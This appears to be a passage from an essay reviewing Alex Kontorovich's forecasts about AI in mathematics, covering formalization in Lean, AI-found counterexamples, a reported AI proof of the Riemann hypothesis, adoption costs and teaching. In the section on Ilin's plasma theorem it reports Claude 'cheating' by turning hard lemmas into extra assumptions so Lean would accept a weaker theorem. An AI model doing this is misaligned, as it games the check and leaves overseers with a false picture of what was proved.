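A year later, AI agents formalized two of the longest proofs in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.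 Axiom's agents, directed by its staff, formalized it in 24 days. They also found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

By Kontorovich's standard, one-off formalizations like these don't count towards the Mathlib forecast until someone canonizes them, because a shortage of definitions to build on is holding him back. Counting lines would be badly misleading. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than eight times as long as Mathlib was in September 2025, and Williams thinks it was probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written. By line count, formal mathematics grew several times over in a day, but a number theorist who lacked the definitions for a new theorem probably still lacked them afterwards.

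One-off proofs do help with another of Kontorovich's hopes, that precise formal statements will let mathematicians use each other's theorems as off-the-shelf parts. In graduate school, he recalls, he could cite only one result without knowing how to prove it, Pierre Deligne's proof of the Weil conjectures. Even an ugly formal proof can be reused as long as its final statement uses Mathlib's definitions. For example, Kontorovich told Scientific American in 2026 that hundreds of papers prove that something is true if the Riemann hypothesis holds. Anyone who formalizes one of those papers can now remove that condition.

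It is too early to judge the Mathlib forecast, since its earliest date is still four years off. If agents can formalize hundreds of pages a day, most of the 5 to 10 years will probably be spent reworking and reviewing the code rather than writing a first formal version.

### Hidden easy problems

Kontorovich also predicted in 2025 that AI would find many open problems that are easier than they look. His example was the Kakeya conjecture over finite fields. Experts had made slow progress on it for years before Zeev Dvir solved it in 2008 with elementary methods. Kontorovich thought there might be many more problems like it that nobody had the stamina to attack with the right mix of techniques.

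This prediction is his clearest success. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, meaning more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Many people had worked on the problem, but according to Kontorovich, they had been trying to lower the known upper bound to Erdős's incorrect value.

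Kontorovich called the counterexample brilliant on the Quanta Magazine panel. He most enjoyed that, a week later, people used its ideas to settle a different question, the sum-product problem. The whole numbers from 1 to n have few different sums, only 2n − 1, but many different products. Powers of 2 have few different products but many different sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that a set of n numbers always has close to n² different sums or close to n² different products, and this too turned out to be false. Kontorovich hoped this was the start of a golden age in which people learn new mathematics from what AI finds.

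An even better fit came in July, when Levent Alpöge posted an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. According to the conjecture, a map defined by polynomials has an inverse if it stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the counterexample's Jacobian determinant, which measures the stretching, is −2 at every point, yet the map sends several points to the same place. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open. The map fits in one social media post, so other mathematicians could check it quickly. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls it "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to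 be able to do", and he distinguishes finding one counterexample from proving a theorem.

AI has found proofs of this kind as well. Monash Lens credits Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, with using a language model to prove another of Erdős's conjectures, number 1196 in the online list. Nature quotes Jared Lichtman comparing one AI result to a chess opening that nobody had thought of because of "human aesthetics and convention". In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. Some of those may fail further checks. In mid-November Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the stricter Lean checks on many of them. Even so, enough cases are already solid to call the forecast right.

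### The Riemann hypothesis

As a corollary, Kontorovich predicted that the hard problems would remain after AI had solved the easy ones. In a September 2025 paper, he wrote that he fully expected the Riemann hypothesis "to remain formidable even for sophisticated AI systems". The same paper contains an argument against this. Kontorovich compared mathematical ability to chess ratings, put the AI of 2025 at about 2300 and the greatest mathematicians above 2800, and asked why AI should not eventually pass 2800.

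His most quoted remark on the subject appeared in the June 2026 issue of Scientific American, where he told the reporter Joseph Howlett, "Nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen." The article, *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, is about why so few mathematicians work on the hypothesis, and Kontorovich was describing the state of the field rather than the limits of AI. His description was fair. In 2024 Maynard and Larry Guth had made the biggest advance in decades, but it was a slight improvement to an old bound, and Maynard himself didn't think it pointed towards a proof. Kontorovich's expectation that nothing would happen proved wrong in less than six months.

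In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. Claude soon gave up and worked instead on what share of the zeros can be proved to lie on the line. After 650 failed ideas, it raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total, as the perfect squares do among the whole numbers. Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that he saw "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis itself.

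He may have been right about the methods, but on November 20 Alpöge and Claude released a proof of the full hypothesis. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had said at the July congress that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

Kontorovich's forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were wrong. What he called distant science fiction in 2023 happened a little over three years later, and a reader in 2025 would hardly have taken "remain formidable" to mean that the problem would be solved in 14 months. One could still defend the word "formidable", because Alpöge, an expert, spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took one prompt.

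### The nightmare proof

In 2023 Kontorovich imagined two ways AI might solve the hypothesis. It might produce a beautiful proof that everyone could follow, which would put him out of business. Or it might produce a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof", a "nightmare scenario" in which people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it.

The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 times as long as the one in Kontorovich's nightmare. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than three years to read at fifty pages a day. Alpöge had said the written version was 250,000 pages, but admitted three days after the announcement that this figure was a joke. He added that he would bet most of the proof was unnecessary.

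He seems to have been right about that. On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that confirmed both versions. The shorter one is about as long as Gauss's first complete proof of sphere packing in dimension 8. Length was therefore the shortest-lived part of the nightmare. But shorter code can be just as hard to understand. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying on November 24, the day before the shorter version appeared, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

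Kontorovich reacted with more disbelief than dread. In *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), an Associated Press story published two days after the announcement, he described "some kind of out-of-body experience" in which he heard himself say that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved. He asked himself whether he understood the proof and answered, "Not yet." He thought a proof that passed the computer's checks, which are far stricter than his own, would very probably satisfy him too, but he would "have to do the work".

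A footnote to the 2023 nightmare suggests that the worry may be unreasonable, because another AI might digest the proof and explain it "in terms we understand". It is too early to judge this. Cutting 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days is a start, but Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

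## How does he expect mathematical research and training to change?

Kontorovich thinks nearly all mathematicians will one day write their own results in Lean. He expects them to switch voluntarily when it saves them time, as they did with LaTeX, the typesetting system they now use for almost everything they write.

### From LaTeX to Lean

Donald Knuth released TeX, the program underneath LaTeX, in 1978. At the time, mathematicians wrote papers by hand and gave them to secretaries, who took weeks or months to return a typed version with new mistakes. For years TeX was too awkward for all but the most enthusiastic. LaTeX made it easier, and almost everybody switched. Kontorovich defines the "Knuth factor" as the time it takes to develop and document a result in LaTeX, divided by the time it takes by hand, and he thinks it fell below 1 around 1990. He includes development time because LaTeX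 also helped people think. When the lemmas keep changing, a draft on a computer is easier to rearrange than a pile of notes.

Kontorovich's formalization factor is the time needed to discover and formalize a result divided by the time needed to discover it and write it up in LaTeX. An older measure, the de Bruijn factor, compares lines of formal code with lines of ordinary proof and is commonly estimated at 4 to 10. Kontorovich thinks line counts stopped mattering once LLMs could write thousands of lines quickly. In September 2025 he put the formalization factor at "perhaps 10, perhaps 100", depending on the field and on how well the mathematician knew Lean.

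Suppose a result takes 200 hours to discover and 50 hours to write up, or 250 in all. If the formal route takes 10 times as long, it takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. If it takes 100 times as long, it takes more than twelve years. Now suppose AI cuts the formalizing to 100 hours. The total is then 300 hours, and the factor is 1.2. The factor drops below 1 once formalizing takes less than the 50 hours of writing, but only if the Lean code replaces the paper. Most mathematicians will presumably still want a paper that people can read. If they write both, the factor can't drop below 1 unless Lean speeds up the discovery, even if formalizing takes no time. If Lean saves 60 hours of rechecking and adds 30 hours of work, the total is 140 + 50 + 30 = 220 hours, and the factor is 0.88.

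Kontorovich gives four conditions for getting there. Mathlib has to cover enough mathematics that stating a new theorem takes little groundwork. Lean has to be as easy to start using as Overleaf, the website where many people write LaTeX without installing anything. AI has to take over the tedious parts. And formal work has to be useful immediately, by catching errors early and reducing tedious case-checking, rather than years later when somebody builds on the result. He thinks the timing depends mainly on the first condition. The arithmetic above suggests that the fourth matters at least as much.

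### What formalizing cost in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about formalizing existing papers, which is only part of the factor. Formalizing a paper by hand can take weeks. In June, *EconCSLib* (2026), on an AI-written Lean library for economics and computation, put the cost of one paper at about a week's use of a $200-a-month AI subscription. One author of *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) verified a research paper with almost no guidance, three months after starting with no Lean experience. The models still struggled badly with definitions. In November, *Paper2Lean* (2026) described a system that had turned 20 optimization papers into Lean projects totaling about 111,000 lines, though people had to correct the output by hand.

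A project from March comes closer to testing the whole factor. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a new theorem about charged plasma in a steady state. Google's Gemini found the proof in a five-turn conversation, and Claude wrote the Lean code with help from the prover Aristotle. Ilin wrote no code, spent about 50 hours supervising over ten days, paid $200, and had the formal proof before the final draft of the ordinary paper. By Kontorovich's definition, the factor was below 1 if the ordinary write-up took more than 50 hours, which is quite possible. But this is only one project, and a theorem that a chatbot could prove in an afternoon is not typical of research.

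Some of those 50 hours went on stopping Claude from cheating. When a lemma was hard, Claude tended to add it to the theorem as an assumption instead of proving it. Lean accepts this, because the weaker theorem is still true. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 assumptions, and the finished version has 12.

Ilin's project also suggests that Kontorovich's first condition may be too strict. Mathlib didn't contain the objects needed to state the theorem, so the AI defined them from scratch, and roughly half the final code is supporting material of this kind. In 2025 Kontorovich had called building one's own foundations "prohibitively expensive". If AI makes it easy, the factor could fall in some fields long before Mathlib covers them. But everyone may then end up with their own incompatible foundations, which is the problem canonization is meant to solve.

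Experts disagree more about how fast to produce such code than about whether it is usable. When Anthropic announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, Kevin Buzzard said such output was "now robust enough to be built upon". A month later, he and six other experts warned against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but expect a badly run one to do "lasting damage".

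The best evidence on the fourth condition comes from *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that helps authors check their own papers. Its makers tested it on three of theirs. In one, five of the seven results were false as printed. The system found a case where the main formula gives 3/2 but the true value is 3/4. Catching such errors before publication is the kind of benefit Kontorovich has in mind. But an AI reviewer found them by reading the ordinary text, before the Lean stage began. Writing the Lean statements raised four more points, all about unclear passages. Authors can therefore get much of the benefit without Lean, which weakens the incentive to switch, though they still need Lean to be sure that nothing else is wrong.

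Kontorovich has given different impressions of how quickly formal verification will spread. In his 2025 paper, he says that the next decade will probably settle whether it becomes as basic as LaTeX. In June 2026, the Simons Foundation reported that he predicted Lean would be ubiquitous "in a few generations". LaTeX took about twelve years to become standard, counting from Knuth's first release of TeX. The costs reported in 2026 fit the shorter estimate better, at least for people willing to let an AI write the code.

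### Parts off the shelf

Kontorovich hopes for more than saving time. Mathematicians feel bound to understand the proof of every result they cite, and he compares them to engineers who have to mine their own metal and forge their own parts. In *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics*, slides he made after volunteers had proved the prime number theorem in April 2024, he compares a big theorem to a rocket carrying people to Mars, with many components that have to work together perfectly. Everyone can see whether the rocket's crew arrives, but with a theorem "all the action happens inside the Brains of individuals". He asks what sort of rockets we would have if one person had to make every part.

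He admits that mathematicians don't fully live up to this ideal. Many papers rely on results such as the classification of finite simple groups that few of their authors have checked, and this makes people nervous. The difficulty grows with the number of collaborators. In Polymath, a series of open online collaborations that Tim Gowers started around 2009, anyone could suggest an idea, but the leaders then had to check it, often outside their own field, or take it on trust. In the prime number project, Kontorovich only had to check that a volunteer's statement was the right one, because Lean checked the proof.

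This works well when a mathematician only needs to know that a result is true, but people also read proofs for their methods. The people who settled the sum-product problem took their techniques from the AI's unit distance construction, and they would have missed them if they had used that result without reading its proof. Kontorovich wants formal proofs that people can read and understand. He describes "proof at multiple resolutions", in which a reader starts with the main idea and zooms in on the formal details only where they are new or suspicious.

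Kontorovich worries that formal languages hide the intuition behind a proof, and that mathematics might split between people who work in them and people who don't. Newer tools such as *PaperFormalizer* may help prevent this split. It presents its questions to authors in ordinary mathematical language, so they can get a verified paper without reading Lean. That would keep the two groups communicating, but authors would have to rely on the software's explanation of what the formal statements mean, and Kontorovich insists on reading those statements himself.

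### Who decides what is worth proving

By July 2026, AI was solving well-known problems, and the hosts of Quanta Magazine's panel asked what would be left for people. Kontorovich said that theorems have no intrinsic value, asking whether there is any "if a theorem falls in the woods and no one cares". He said that mathematicians value theorems, and that AI companies do too for now, because a famous proof is good advertising for a model. He expected the companies to need something more useful "pretty soon" and move on, leaving mathematicians with a fantastic tool.

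The companies had not moved on by late November. After the panel, they released the Fermat formalization, the Navier–Stokes result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kontorovich gave no date, and he may still be right, because the companies have fewer famous problems left to use as advertising each time they solve one.

Kontorovich told the audience that theorems have no value except to mathematicians, but his own examples suggest otherwise. For 2,000 years people asked whether Euclid's fifth postulate, the one about parallel lines, followed from the other four. The question seemed useless, but it eventually led to Einstein's general relativity. His point is that the value lay in the whole line of inquiry rather than in any one theorem. That gives companies good reason to lose interest in such research, and it is also why someone else has good reason to keep funding it.

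Someone also has to choose the questions. Kontorovich said an AI can pose its own, but a person has to tell it to, and "someone is paying the electric bill". He concluded that work will get done only if people value it. This is probably true, but it is less reassuring for mathematicians than it seems, because the person paying could be a company executive, and people can value an answer without employing a mathematician to find it.

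Kontorovich recounts that Gowers foresaw something like this in 2000, predicting a golden age, possibly short, in which people and computers would do mathematics together. After it, only a few outstanding mathematicians would find proofs that computers couldn't. Eventually, mathematicians would learn to operate theorem-proving machines and look for uses for them, which would "hardly be pure mathematics as we know it today". In 2025 Kontorovich was more hopeful. He expected people to keep choosing problems, noticing connections between fields and supplying the ideas that guide a machine's search. He also expected the hardest problems to resist AI, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has weakened that part of his answer. His July 2026 argument is stronger because it doesn't require AI to be bad at anything.

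Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study who was on the same panel, doubts that proof was ever the central activity. He thinks of his work as storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. In graduate school, he met people much better at mathematics than he was, and he was happy to spend his life on it anyway. He expects to feel the same about machines.

Venkatesh's essay *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* raises a harder problem for Kontorovich's off-the-shelf parts. Venkatesh argues that mathematicians invent concepts partly to make long arguments manageable for the human mind. A machine that can handle the long arguments removes that need. He once built an elaborate theory to decide whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but he wouldn't have built it if a computer could have given him the answer. He thinks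 machines could change mathematical concepts so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would barely understand each other.

Kontorovich made a similar point on the panel, using the example of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who compiled huge tables of primes by hand. Without that work, Gauss might never have noticed how the density of primes is related to the logarithm, the pattern behind the prime number theorem. Kontorovich said he would still choose to have the technology. Venkatesh would rather use its arrival to put human understanding at the center of mathematics. Both want people to understand more mathematics, but Venkatesh worries more about what they will stop inventing.

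### Forklifts in the gym

Kontorovich tells his students three stories about forklifts. In the first, you use a forklift to load heavy pallets onto a truck. In the second, you move pallets that don't need moving, to learn to drive the forklift. In the third, you go to the gym, put 200 pounds on the bench press, and use the forklift to lift it ten times. He compares real analysis homework to the gym, because the answers are in the back of the book and students do the exercises to build what he calls stamina for frustration.

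He says test scores now have two peaks instead of one. In his account, students do well if they ask an AI about a word they don't understand rather than waiting five days for office hours, while those who paste in the homework get the answers and then fail the test. This is a teacher's observation, with no figures to support it. Stronger students may be the ones who use AI sensibly, in which case AI would explain less of the gap than he suggests.

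Lean itself could be a forklift of this kind. In 2025 Kontorovich was teaching undergraduate real analysis as a video game in Lean, because the screen always shows the current assumptions and goal. He argues that teaching proofs only in prose is like teaching chess by reading out moves without a board. He concedes that learning to picture the board in one's head may be essential to becoming a mathematician. Students playing the game still have to choose the proof steps, which avoids part of the problem, but the game doesn't show whether they can later work without the screen.

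A graduate student told the July panel that beginners need easy open problems to gain confidence, and that AI might solve them all. Kontorovich's forecast of hidden easy problems, one of his most successful, describes what the student feared. Ravi Vakil shared the worry. A good first problem used to be adapting a known theorem to a slightly different setting where the adviser was sure it would also hold, which required the student to understand the theorem thoroughly. Vakil thinks AI models can now solve such problems, and that advisers need to find new kinds. He also worries about universities using AI as a pretext to cut graduate places and research funding, which he said was already happening.

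Kontorovich replied that the main point was always what students learn, rather than the new theorem. By changing the setting a little, they find out why the original proof works and where it breaks, and they can still do this with an AI's help. This is a good answer about learning but a weaker one about careers, because a result that anyone can get from a chatbot won't impress a hiring committee. When another student raised this, he said that publication counts had never mattered as much as letters from professors who knew the applicant. Professors base those letters partly on what a student has proved, though, so students are still under pressure to prove new results. Vakil's department has started interviewing applicants to its graduate program, and Venkatesh is considering interviews for postdocs.

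An audience member at the panel said that mathematics used to need only pen and paper, but the best models now belong to private companies and cost more than some researchers can afford. Kontorovich answered that many groups, including his own, are building open-source models, which are behind but catching up, and that they need more resources.

Ilin's costs suggest how important that effort is. The $200 subscription covered computing that would have cost about $6,300 at the prices developers pay, and Aristotle was free at the time. If the companies lose interest in mathematics, as Kontorovich expects, they may also stop offering these tools so cheaply, and mathematicians can be sure of keeping only the models they can run themselves.
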